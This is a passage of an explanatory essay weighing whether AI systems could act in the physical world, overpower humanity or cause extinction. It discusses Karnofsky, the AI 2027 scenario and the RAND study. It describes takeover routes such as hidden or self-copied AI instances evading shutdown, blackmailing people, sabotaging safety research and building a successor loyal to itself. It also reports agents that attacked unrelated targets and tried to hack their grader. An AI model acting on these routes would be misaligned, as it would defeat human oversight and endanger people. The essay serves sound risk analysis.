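None of this involved physical machinery, about which there is less evidence. AISI has another simulation, Cooling Tower, which models an industrial control system. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to solve it, in three of ten tries. In November 2026, *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (Geller, 2026) reported that AI had exposed weaknesses in internet-connected devices, including some relevant to critical infrastructure.

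AI systems can probably reach some industrial equipment already, especially where the defenders are weak, but causing lasting harm is harder. A safety valve that opens under pressure works regardless of the computer's commands, and staff may be able to run the equipment by hand, as the Ukrainians did. Places that have dismissed the people who could do this, as in the earlier power grid example, have lost much of that protection.

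### Robots

A robot is in one way a better tool than a hired person, because it can't refuse an instruction or report a suspicious one. But it has to be connected to a network, physically able to do the job and running software good enough to control it. Most existing robots can do only one kind of job, such as vacuuming floors or welding car parts. A hacker who took over a welding arm could injure someone standing next to it but could not make it travel anywhere else.

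Humanoid robots are supposed to be more flexible. In August 2026, a woman in San Francisco tried a $30-an-hour humanoid housekeeper from Tau Robotics and thought it did a solid job, but *Present-Day Developments* (De La Cruz, 2026) points out that a person was controlling it remotely.

This is evidence that AI can't yet do the work, but it also supports a claim by Yudkowsky and Soares that software now limits robots more than hardware does. The same machine cleaned an apartment when a person controlled it. It lacked a program that could look at a room, decide what to pick up and close the robot's fingers correctly.

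Language models could learn from an enormous body of existing writing, but nobody has an equivalent record of what physical tasks feel like, such as loosening a rusted pipe. Companies are paying to fill that gap. *Robotics companies pay people to film themselves doing dishes and chores* (Komando, 2026) explains that robots can't learn hand movements from the internet, so robotics firms buy footage of people doing housework. *AI lab offers free plumbing and HVAC repairs across three cities* (Tom's Hardware) reports that one AI lab gives away home repairs in return for recordings from cameras and sensors that the workers wear.

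Yudkowsky and Soares think training in simulation will help, because a robot's software can practice there much faster than in real time. Such training has already produced impressive results. It should help least where simulations are least accurate, which probably includes wet dishes and old plumbing.

A software problem is no more reassuring than a hardware one. Building millions of better robots would take years, and everyone would see the factories, whereas better software could reach every robot of a given model in an afternoon. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the longer AI takes to become very capable, the more robots there will be for it to control, and that companies may put their AI systems in charge of those robots, so the AI would not need to hack them. For now, though, an AI that took over the world's humanoid robots would control a modest number of clumsy machines that people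 still have to charge and repair.

### Laboratories and factories

An AI might not need its own robots if it could order physical work from others, as small companies do when they upload a design and have the parts delivered. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligence might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. It would also need a working design, assistants who can carry out its instructions and suppliers who fill its orders. Suppliers may ask who the customer is, and because first designs usually fail, the AI would usually have to place more orders, giving people more chances to ask questions.

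AI has already run experiments in an automated laboratory. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments on making proteins outside living cells. Ginkgo's machines carried them out and sent back the results, which the model used to plan the next round. After more than 36,000 different mixtures, it had cut the cost of making the protein by about 40%. People still prepared the chemicals, loaded the machines and supervised. The problem also suited AI because the machines could score every attempt quickly.

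Most laboratories rely on people's hands, so it matters how well a model can guide someone who has never done the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best AI models of mid-2025, with the filters for dangerous requests turned off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instruction in the techniques.

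The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

The AI group did somewhat better in other ways. It had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. Using a statistical model that combined all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

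The lack of a significant difference does not show that AI was useless. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few people in either group finished them that the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its results are therefore better evidence against a huge effect than against a moderate one.

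The participants' experience may explain why the models did not help more. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A video can show how to handle a tool or what healthy cells look like, which is hard to explain in text. The AI group's opinion of the models fell over the weeks, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. The models also made mistakes that beginners didn't know enough to catch.

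The same kind of help makes a much bigger difference for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding problems from about 5% to over 17%. A model can supply most of an answer to a written question, but it can't give someone the manual skill that physical work requires.

The trial is good evidence against the idea that a mid-2025 chatbot could turn almost anyone into a competent laboratory worker. It is much weaker evidence about Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario, in which the AI would be far more capable and its assistants might be trained biologists. Hong and colleagues mention other studies in which AI sped up the work of trained researchers, who can tell when a suggestion is wrong. The models in the trial are also more than a year old, and participants were free to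 ignore them. Nobody has published a comparable trial in which a current model directs the work.

### Access is not control

The "only software" objection fails if one of these channels works, and at least two of them do. AI agents can get people to do physical tasks, and they can break into computers, some of which control machines. A takeover would require much more, because people would have to be unable to take that access away. Today a bank can freeze an agent's account, a hired courier can quit, and a company can shut down the computers the agent runs on.

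The channels could support one another. An AI could use money from hacking to pay workers to install more computers. But each step creates another record or witness, and an AI that relied on stealth would have to avoid suspicion throughout, until people could no longer stop it. An AI that people had willingly put in charge of bank accounts, robots and the power supply would have much less to hide.

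## Whether AI systems could overpower humanity

People can use the same means of affecting the physical world that AI systems can. Criminals, companies and governments already hire strangers, hack networks and run factories, and none of them controls the world. The argument that AI systems could take over therefore needs a reason to think they would be better at using these means than everyone trying to stop them. They might be far more intelligent than people, or about as capable but extremely numerous. An objection to one of these arguments often doesn't apply to the other.

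### Winning by intelligence

The argument from intelligence often starts with chimpanzees. A chimpanzee is stronger than a person of the same size, but chimpanzees survive in the wild only where people leave them enough forest. Humans gained this power over them without a war, and chimpanzees can't contest a logging permit because they can't understand what one is. If a superintelligence understood the world that much better than we do, we might lose to it without ever knowing what we were competing over.

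Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives a more detailed version. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, summarizes it in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes. In this version, a superintelligence could do the research needed to improve itself, hack into software worldwide, manipulate people, and make a lot of money quickly. It could also design weapons that are cheap to build but powerful enough to defeat armies. It would plan well enough to avoid any takeover attempt that people could detect and stop.

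The comparison with chimpanzees is not straightforward, because humans did not get their power over other apes from intelligence alone. They also needed tools, crops and institutions accumulated over tens of thousands of years. One clever person alone in a forest would have little power over the chimpanzees there. A superintelligence would have a much better start, because it could use what people have already written and built. But it would start on computers that people own and can switch off, a kind of control that chimpanzees never had over humans.

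Sienicki and Sienicki also separate intelligence from other things that make a system powerful, such as freedom to act, resources, authority and coordination. A brilliant model that only answers questions may affect the world less than a mediocre one with the authority to approve a bank's loans.

People sometimes reason that a superintelligence would be sure to defeat humanity even if we can't predict how, just as a top chess program is sure to beat a human who can't predict its moves. The physicist and science fiction writer Shahin Kaveh objects in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (2026) that friction and shortages of material limit even the best plan in the physical world, unlike in chess.

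Some contests reward intelligence more than others. Even a superintelligence couldn't beat a careful child at tic-tac-toe, because the child can always force a draw. Greater intelligence probably helps a lot in hacking and political persuasion, as it does in chess. It helps much less in shipping iron ore, since a genius can't make the ship go much faster. A superintelligence would do best against humanity if it could win before either side had to move much physical material.

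### Winning by number

Karnofsky thinks AI could defeat humanity without being superintelligent. He sets aside why AI systems would try to overthrow humanity and asks whether systems with roughly human abilities could succeed if they worked together. He imagines a system, arriving around 2036, that can do anything a person can do working remotely. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trained it would already own enough hardware to run an enormous number of copies.

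His figures are loosely based on a report by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. Training takes 10³⁰ operations, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. Dividing one by the other gives

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

which is about 317 million years of work. If the training took a year, the same hardware could run about 317 million copies at once for the next year. That is over 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population.

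The result depends only on the ratio of training compute to the compute needed to run a copy, and both figures are very uncertain. Karnofsky's figure for running a copy is a tenth of the report's central estimate. The first row below uses his numbers. The others show the result if running a copy takes ten times as much compute, if training takes a hundredth as much, or both.

| Operations to train | Operations per second to run one copy | Years of work |
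|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | about 317 million |
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ | about 32 million |
| 10²⁸ | 10¹⁴ | about 3 million |
| 10²⁸ | 10¹⁵ | about 300,000 |

Karnofsky says the report's central estimates would make his argument stronger, because human-level AI would arrive later, when there is more hardware to run it on. By the same logic, human-level AI that arrives sooner and takes less compute to train would start with fewer copies. An organization of 300,000 tireless experts would be formidable, but it could not overwhelm humanity by sheer numbers.

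The population could then grow, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers and research ways to run more copies on each computer. Karnofsky thinks this could quickly lead to billions of copies, with an economy at least as big as the human one.

Having many copies helps AI systems overpower humanity only if the copies act together. Copies of one model share their training, which may make cooperation easier for them than for people. But if one copy negotiates for a buyer and another for the seller, and each cares only about its own assignment, they are opponents. Karnofsky's argument depends on the copies sharing a goal that matters more to them than their assignments do.

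The copies would also need somewhere safe to run, because people could shut down most of them by closing a few large server sites. Karnofsky suggests that the copies could persuade, bribe or blackmail people into renting property for them, or make a company's servers appear to be doing the company's work. He compares them to rebels before a civil war, who hold off on isolated, doomed attacks and wait until they can win together. He thinks creating only a few AI systems might not help, because a single escaped system could copy itself onto the large amount of hardware left unused.

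Karnofsky acknowledges that this part is much more speculative than the arithmetic, and the arithmetic is evidence against some of it. A leading AI chip of the mid-2020s does about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so it could run at most ten of his copies. Running 317 million would take about 32 million chips and, at a kilowatt per chip, as much electricity as 32 large nuclear reactors produce. Chips will improve, but a population that size would be very hard to hide. Ten thousand copies would be much easier to hide, since they would need only about a thousand chips and a megawatt of power.

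### A scenario with dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how AI could overpower humanity. In the "race" ending, one of two, companies and governments see warning signs but continue developing AI.

In the scenario "AI 2027", a fictional American company called OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4 in September 2027. Each copy is better at AI research than any human and thinks about 50 times as fast, so together they do the work of 15 million researchers. The scenario does not assume that progress grows in proportion to the number of researchers. OpenBrain's algorithms improve only about 50 times as fast as they would without AI, because the copies have to wait for scarce computers to run their experiments.

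An older model finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging safety research. In October, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it, because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests instead of the company's.

By December, Agent-5 is advising some of the most powerful people in the US government. It could attempt a coup, but people could probably still shut it down, so it makes itself useful and waits. In 2028 it convinces the US military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while the Chinese AI tells Beijing the same about the US. Both countries set up special economic zones, where AI directs human workers through their phones and augmented-reality glasses as they build robot factories. By the end of the year, the factories are making a million robots a month.

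In 2029 the two AIs propose a peace deal in which a system they design together, Consensus-1, will replace them both. It serves their goals, although people think it will serve both countries. In mid-2030 it decides that humans are in the way of its expansion and kills almost all of them with biological weapons. The scenario does not establish whether such an attack could kill everyone.

The scenario puts the last plausible chance for people to keep control in December 2027, two and a half years before the attack, so the date of the attack matters less than it seems to. After that chance passes, people give Agent-5 nearly everything it requests. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the story would work even if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist, because it mostly recommends what officials already want to do. This makes the story more believable than one in which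 a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything, but it also means that officials could change the outcome if they wanted to do something else.

The writers present this as one of many possible futures. They thought 2027 was the most likely year for AI to reach this level, but their median estimates were somewhat later, and they thought events in the crucial year could plausibly take five times as long. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, reports that in their November 2026 update they still expect an AI that can match an AI company's researchers in 2027.

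### Ships, factories and wars

Kaveh accepts that superintelligence is possible and that it could have the wrong goals. He complains that people who predict extinction spend tens of thousands of words on the computer science but only two or three vague paragraphs on the killing. He thinks they treat the physical world like a computer to hack, and assume that an AI could copy global supply chains overnight. He argues that moving enough material to build a machine civilization would take a long time, and that an AI could not prepare a coordinated worldwide attack without anybody noticing.

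The scenario's own figures support him on timing. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that a self-supporting robot economy would double in about a year, and note that a car factory produces roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year. Suppose the factories make a million robots a month at the end of 2028 and double their output every year. By the end of March 2030 they would have made about 24 million more, or one for every 340 people on Earth. But in the story, machines have filled the economic zones and "large parts of the ocean" by early 2030, which requires much faster growth. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that trade with the human economy would speed things up and that doubling times might eventually fall to weeks, but the precedents they offer are plants and insects, not factories.

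If people had lost control by the end of 2027, a buildup that took twenty years instead of two would lead to the same outcome, unless they used the extra time to regain control. Kaveh's point about materials is therefore a good argument against the 2030 date, but weaker support for the "Probably Ever" in his title.

The objection about secrecy also applies to only part of the story. Investors openly put trillions of dollars into the robot factories, and governments waive the regulations. The AI has to hide only its intentions and, at the end, its weapons. Preparing weapons in secret for a dozen cities would be very hard for a group of fugitives, but much easier for a system that already ran the laboratories, the transport and most of the monitoring.

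Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, makes a related argument in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He was responding to a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic who told the television host Anderson Cooper in September 2026 that humanity might not be here in five years. Marcus writes that people who make such predictions imagine the greatest war in history but seem to know nothing about how war works. He thinks they underestimate humanity and need to explain how a superintelligence with a motive to annihilate humanity would do it. He thinks the best attempt at an explanation is in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, but finds it unconvincing.

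Military history offers some evidence that an AI with superior technology could still fail to defeat humanity. The United States had far better technology than the Taliban and spent twenty years in Afghanistan without defeating them. Armies run out of fuel, misread their enemies and find that plans that worked in exercises fail in combat. An AI would enter a war against humanity without ever having fought one, and it could not practice on a real opponent without revealing itself. However, the United States was trying to leave a working state behind, which limited how it could fight. An AI that didn't care what happened to the population would not have that limit.

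Marcus's criticism applies best to stories that involve a war. The "race" ending has no war, because the machines already control the weapons when they attack and nobody can fight back. A critic would have to show that governments would not give machines so much control to rule that story out, and knowledge of war doesn't help much with that.

### When an off switch works

The simplest answer to these arguments is that people could turn the computers off. When asked about extinction in 2016, Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, replied by asking whether people wouldn't notice it happening and do so. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes his reply.

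Switching a system off works if people notice the problem in time, know which machines are involved, can reach them, and can do without them. Today these conditions usually hold. A company that catches a model misbehaving on its own servers can revoke its access or shut it down. Sienicki and Sienicki call shutdown a practical and effective safeguard in many settings, but they have doubts about cases where one of these conditions fails.

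Noticing the problem may be the hardest part, because a system that planned to resist would have a reason to behave well until it could succeed. People can act before they understand a problem, for example by setting automatic limits that cut off a system when it does something unusual. But a sensitive alarm also goes off when nothing is wrong. Suppose one model in 50 is secretly sabotaging its owners' work, and a test flags 95% of the saboteurs and 10% of the other models. Only about one alarm in six would be real. The committee in *AI 2027* is in roughly this position, because the tests that flag Agent-4 have a history of false alarms and stopping would mean losing the company's lead.

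An organization that depends on an AI system finds it harder to act on a correct alarm, as in the earlier power grid example. This is also the easiest problem to prevent, since the organization can keep some of the people who used to do the work, maintain a backup system and practice using it. These measures cost money every year and appear to achieve nothing until the organization needs them.

An AI system would also be harder to shut down if it had copied itself. If it had copied itself to ten places, and people had a 90% chance of finding each copy, they would have only about a 35% chance of finding them all. A single surviving copy would be much less dangerous than the original system, though, because it would have lost most of its computers and people would be looking for it. Swoboda and colleagues argue that backups could make a complete shutdown nearly impossible. Even if they are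 right, repeated partial shutdowns could still end a takeover attempt if people carried them out faster than the AI could recover.

Turning a system off also does not undo what it has already done. Stolen passwords it has published stay public, and a courier it has hired continues with the delivery.

### The claim about the internet

In September 2026, many people read that AI might soon be impossible to shut off. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, gave a timeframe of 6 to 12 months. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*, summarized the CEO's warning as a takeover of the internet "as soon as six months from now".

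Both were reporting on Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), whose wording was more limited. The essay starts from that summer's incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable group could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

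A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that an attacker controls remotely. Criminals have built large ones without AI. The Conficker worm spread to millions of computers in 2008 and 2009, and many were still infected years later. Amodei fears a much larger botnet that would be harder to remove, but it would not amount to control over humanity. It would also do less than the trillion dollars of damage that Carlsmith's fourth premise requires, and people could still recover even if that premise were met.

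A botnet would not supply the computers for Karnofsky's army of AI copies either. Most computers on the internet are phones, routers and office machines, which are far too weak to run a leading AI model. The machines that can run one are mostly in data centers, whose owners pay for the electricity and have a strong interest in what their chips are doing.

Amodei's claim is therefore a conditional forecast of what such a group could do, though the headlines made it sound more like a prediction of what will happen. The forecast is still alarming, and it comes from someone who can see unreleased models and who argues in the essay for slowing down his own industry. The period he named runs from March to September 2027, so it's too early to say whether he was right.

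The OpenAI incident is also some evidence that copies would cooperate, as Karnofsky assumes. According to Amodei, the agents acted like a fanatically devoted collective. But they were working on one company's task, and millions of copies with different employers might not behave that way.

### Checkpoints

Some critics argue that people would have many chances to prevent a takeover before they needed an off switch. The psychologist Steven Pinker advises against building an all-powerful doomsday computer in the first place. Swoboda and colleagues collect five relevant decisions from the public debate: whether to build a superintelligence, whether to give up control of the resources it needs, whether to automate the whole economy, whether to let it have weapons of mass destruction, and whether to shut it down if it becomes threatening.

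They think the four that come after a superintelligence exists are unpromising. A system much better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking could make its own money, break into weapons systems that nobody had given it access to, and prepare in advance for a shutdown. This reply relies heavily on the definition of superintelligence. It repeats the chess argument, inferring that the system would find a way because it is smarter, and it has little bearing on AI systems that are only as capable as people. A human-level system might well fail to break into a nuclear command network, and its failure could warn everyone.

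Swoboda and colleagues are more hopeful about the decision whether to build a superintelligence at all, but they note that people would have to recognize a dangerous system before it exists and then agree not to build it. When an open letter in 2023 asked AI companies to pause for six months, none did. The record has since improved slightly. By late 2026, some companies were calling for a slower pace, and Anthropic had delayed a model by a few weeks.

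The number of checkpoints may also be falsely reassuring. If each of five checkpoints had an independent 50% chance of stopping a takeover, only about 3% of attempts would get past them all. But a government that builds a dangerous system because it fears a rival will probably connect it to weapons and hesitate to shut it down for the same reason. If the same pressure determined the outcome at all five, the chance of getting past them could be close to 50%. Treating the checkpoints as independent is the mistake that Soares found in Carlsmith's multiplication, except that here it makes people look safer than they are.

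### Power stations and chip factories

The AI researcher Blake Richards and colleagues argue that an AI would need people as much as people need oxygen-producing plants. Swoboda and colleagues, who discuss their article, report that Richards and his colleagues think a superintelligence would recognize this and try to preserve humanity, at least until the economy was fully automated.

Replacement chips may be the hardest thing for an AI to get without people, because they come from a few extremely complicated factories that rely on thousands of specialized suppliers. In *AI 2027*, one Taiwanese company still makes over 80% of America's AI chips in August 2027. An AI that won a sudden war that year could not have replaced its computers and would have had nobody to fix the power lines.

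This objection is strong against a sudden takeover, provided the AI cares what happens to it afterwards. It is weaker against a gradual one, because companies have good commercial reasons to automate mines, factories and power stations. In *AI 2027*, people make large profits by building the robot economy that makes them unnecessary.

### Rival AI systems

AI systems might also keep one another in check. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the AI 2027 scenario gives new powers to only one side. He argues that a world that could design biological weapons this way would also have much better defenses against them, so a biological attack would be far from certain to succeed.

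Karnofsky thinks a balance of power is a reasonable answer to many stories about AI, but not to one in which the AI systems have more in common with one another than with people. If they coordinated, only their total strength compared with ours would matter. In the "race" ending, the American and Chinese systems coordinate despite having different goals, because both would rather divide the world than fight over it.

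The American and Chinese AIs would need a way to trust each other. In *AI 2027*, they design Consensus-1 together and then replace themselves with it in stages, under inspection, so that neither can cheat without facing a system that enforces the agreement. The idea is ingenious, but nobody has done anything like it. It also requires both systems to be misaligned. If the Chinese system had been loyal to its government, it could have exposed the American one and would have had good reason to.

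The outcome therefore depends on whether alignment failures tend to happen together. If every company trained its systems in much the same way, they might all fail in the same way, and ten systems would be little safer than one. If the failures were mostly independent, an AI planning a takeover would have to hide from rivals about as capable as itself. Even in *AI 2027*, an older model catches Agent-4, but the people it warns fail to respond adequately. If progress was very fast, a rival months behind would be a less reliable monitor, since the leader might be able to deceive it.

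### Powerful AI and powerless people

All these arguments are about who would win a contest between AI and humans, but AI could become very powerful without one. The philosopher Adam Bales has asked what else, besides AI gaining power, would have to be true for humans to be left without it. It is easy to confuse AI gaining power with humans losing it because in a war one side's gain is usually the other's loss.

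Tarsney's pizza example shows that power need not work that way. Even when an AI and people want incompatible things, people lose power only if the AI can get its way despite their objections and no court, rival or other AI can overrule it. A government would gain power from a superintelligent adviser it could ignore or replace. But it would lose most of that power if it could no longer judge the advice or manage without the adviser, even if the adviser never disobeyed an order.

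The army of a stable democracy could probably overthrow the government quickly, but in some countries it has not tried for centuries. Officers mostly want the same things as other citizens, soldiers might refuse to fire on fellow citizens, and a general who seized power would still need the cooperation of workers such as tax collectors and train drivers. These restraints might not apply to AI systems, because they might not share our goals, their copies might not refuse orders, and they would not need human workers in an automated economy.

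## Whether AI could kill every human

An AI might not have to kill many people to overpower humanity, just as a general can seize a country without killing most of its people. The claim that AI could kill everyone therefore needs its own argument, which has to explain what would kill even the people on remote islands, at polar research stations and on farms that manage without electricity. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that even a process that could devastate the world's institutions would need some further mechanism to kill the survivors.

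Humans have survived every plague, famine and war so far, but that record is less reassuring than it seems, because any species able to look back over its past will find that it has not died out yet. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of academic work on the subject, adds that some past cataclysms might wipe out humans if they happened now.

### The RAND study

In May 2025, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published the most detailed attempt to work out whether AI could kill every human. They are researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American institute known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy. Michael Vermeer describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed",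 and then tried to disprove it.

Vermeer and his coauthors assumed that the AI wanted everyone dead and asked only whether it could succeed. They did not count the collapse of society, or even the death of nearly everyone, as success. Assuming the motive let them avoid the argument about what AI systems will want, but it also means that they did not estimate how likely extinction is. Vermeer doubts that such estimates are much use to governments.

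RAND examined nuclear war, pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate. Its nuclear scenarios, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, were a government that gives AI a role in launch decisions, an AI that deceives the officials in charge, and an AI that gains control of the weapons without permission. None of these would lead to extinction, even if every warhead exploded. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

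They were less sure about pathogens. They thought it was probably possible to design pathogens that would kill almost everyone, and that AI could help spread them around the world quickly. The main obstacle to extinction is that some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood what was happening, and the AI would have to reach them too. The team could not determine whether pathogens were a likely extinction risk and would not rule them out.

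Heating the planet was the scenario that came closest to refuting their hypothesis. People could survive faster ordinary warming by moving toward the poles. But industry can make gases far more potent than carbon dioxide, and Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tons of them would leave humans nowhere to live. That is less than the world's yearly output of plastic, though making it would still be an enormous industrial project to hide from international monitors. The team called this a true extinction threat but could not say what AI would contribute to it. A human government with the same factories could presumably do the same.

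The hypothesis narrowly held, partly because "conclusively" is a high standard. Vermeer concludes that killing everyone would be very hard and that it is "not absurd" to say AI could do it.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of these risks, objected that a superintelligence would have no reason to limit itself to the three methods the researchers had thought of. This is fair, and it means the study can't rule out that AI could cause extinction. But researchers can't assess a method that nobody has described, and the same objection would apply to a study of thirty methods. The RAND team chose the threats that people most often describe as existential, which seems a sensible place to start.

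### How many survivors are enough

To show how hard it would be to kill everyone, Vermeer considers a pathogen that kills 99.99% of people. Of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people, about 820,000 would survive. He thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

| Share of people killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 99% | 82 million |
| 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 |
| 99.99999% | 820 |

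To leave only 4,000 people, a disaster would have to kill all but one person in every two million.

The number of survivors matters less if they can't find one another. Suppose a disease infects everyone and spares one person in 10,000 at random. A city of a million people would have 100 survivors, and a town of 10,000 would have one, who might well die of hunger or an infected cut. Now suppose a second disease kills everyone it infects but never reaches one person in 10,000. As many people survive, but they live together in places the disease missed, with farms, boats and somebody who knows how to deliver a baby. Humanity would probably be in a better position after the second disease.

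A few thousand survivors would have a chance of recovery but no guarantee. The RAND team warned that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, and that a capable attacker might combine several methods. If two disasters each spared one person in 10,000 at random, about 82 people would survive both. In practice there would probably be more, because people who survived the first disaster by living somewhere remote would be more likely than average to survive the second.

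### Four things an AI would need

Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction, and that it would fail if it lacked any one of them. It would need extinction as its objective, because none of their scenarios could happen by accident. It would need control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants. It would have to persuade people to help while hiding its plan, since people who discovered the plan early enough could stop it. And it would have to keep running without people, because it would still have survivors to pursue after society collapsed.

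The last requirement is especially hard to meet, because as an attack succeeded, it would kill the people the AI still depended on. According to The Sociable, the RAND team thought that the infrastructure AI depends on today would almost certainly shut down in the pathogen scenario. The AI might then stop working while hundreds of thousands of people were still alive.

The Observatory thinks the team overestimated the need for capable robots, since an AI could hire or persuade people to do the physical work. That is plausible in the early stages, when the workers might not know what the work was for. It is much less plausible at the end, when everyone would know and money would be worth very little to the last people alive.

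The requirement that the AI aim at extinction is easier to dispute, because extinction could be a side effect. People wiped out the dodo within about a century of settling on Mauritius without setting out to. They hunted it, cleared its forests and brought in animals that ate its eggs. Unlike the dodo, humans would notice that their habitat was disappearing and organize to prevent it, so an AI could cause extinction this way only if people had lost the power to stop it. The RAND team's claim about intent covers only the three scenarios they studied, which all start with people still in charge.

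An AI may also come to meet all four requirements together. Companies already have commercial reasons to build an automated economy, which would give an AI both control of physical systems and a way to survive without people. Vermeer accepts that someone could plausibly create an AI that met all four requirements, perhaps unintentionally.

### If control comes first

The Observatory's main objection is that the RAND team studied the wrong kind of attack. People who seize power seldom kill everyone in the territory they want, but show enough strength to make resistance seem pointless. The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed about 1,150 people and after which the Netherlands surrendered. Killing about 0.01% of the Dutch population was enough for control, whereas even killing 99.99% of people would not be enough for extinction in Vermeer's example.

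The comparison leaves out that more than 2,000 Dutch soldiers had also died in five days of fighting, and that a German army was already in the country to enforce the surrender. An AI would need some equivalent of that army. The comparison also leaves out that the occupation ended after five years because Allied armies came from outside the Netherlands. This omission strengthens the Observatory's case, since after a worldwide takeover there would be nobody outside to end it.

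The Observatory argues that once an AI had control, it could cause extinction by any means and at any pace. It would already control the physical systems, would have much less need to hide its plans from people who could not stop it, and could wait until machines had replaced every worker it depended on. That would leave only one of the four requirements, the objective. Isolated communities would also lose most of their protection, because hiding from a disease for a year is much easier than hiding for centuries from a system that runs the satellites.

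With enough time, an AI might not need a weapon. If, for whatever reason, each generation under its control were half the size of the one before, about 3,900 people would be left after 21 generations, or roughly 600 years, even if nobody had died violently. The survival arithmetic is reassuring about a sudden attack because survivors would have time to recover, but that reassurance doesn't apply if whatever caused the decline is still in control.

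The RAND study is good evidence that an AI would struggle to kill everyone while people still ran the world and could fight back, but weak evidence about what could happen after they lost control. The Observatory concludes that the findings are vastly overconfident. That is too harsh if we read them as answers to the question the team asked, though they don't support a general verdict on extinction by AI.

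Both sides could therefore be right, and the important disagreement is about whether an AI would take control first. Without control, it would probably fail to kill everyone even with an extremely lethal weapon, which it would not need once its control was secure. But the reply makes extinction easier only by making the large assumption that a takeover has succeeded. It also doesn't establish that an AI with nothing left to fear from people would want them dead.

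### Barriers between disaster and extinction

To keep track of such assumptions, Sienicki and Sienicki treat a route to extinction as a series of barriers that would all have to fail, and ask for separate evidence about each. In one illustrative sequence, developers fail to give a system acceptable goals, and their tests miss the problem or managers ignore the results. The system gets enough access to do damage, regulators don't prevent its use, and the people who try to stop it act too late. The result might be a worldwide catastrophe, but for everyone to die, whatever could have kept some people alive would also have to fail.

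The RAND team assumed an AI that wants to kill everyone, so it started this sequence after the first barrier had failed. Misuse can skip that barrier, because a person who wanted everyone dead could supply the objective that the RAND team thought an AI would need, even if the AI followed instructions perfectly. Very few people want everyone dead.

Like the checkpoints against a takeover, these barriers could fail together. For example, disease monitoring, hospitals and emergency food deliveries all need electricity and working communications. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a communications failure can delay the repairs that would end it.

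Their probability accounting also shows where the Observatory's argument fits. They apply it to all three existential endpoints together, but for extinction alone it becomes

P(extinction) = P(catastrophe) × P(extinction, given catastrophe) + P(extinction without that catastrophe).

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe on the scale of civilization, a 5% chance that such a catastrophe would end in extinction, and a 1% chance of extinction by some other route. The total chance of extinction is 0.10 × 0.05 + 0.01, or 1.5%. Two thirds of that comes from the 1% term, which includes slow extinction after a peaceful takeover. A study of sudden attacks could show that the first term is tiny without changing the 1%.

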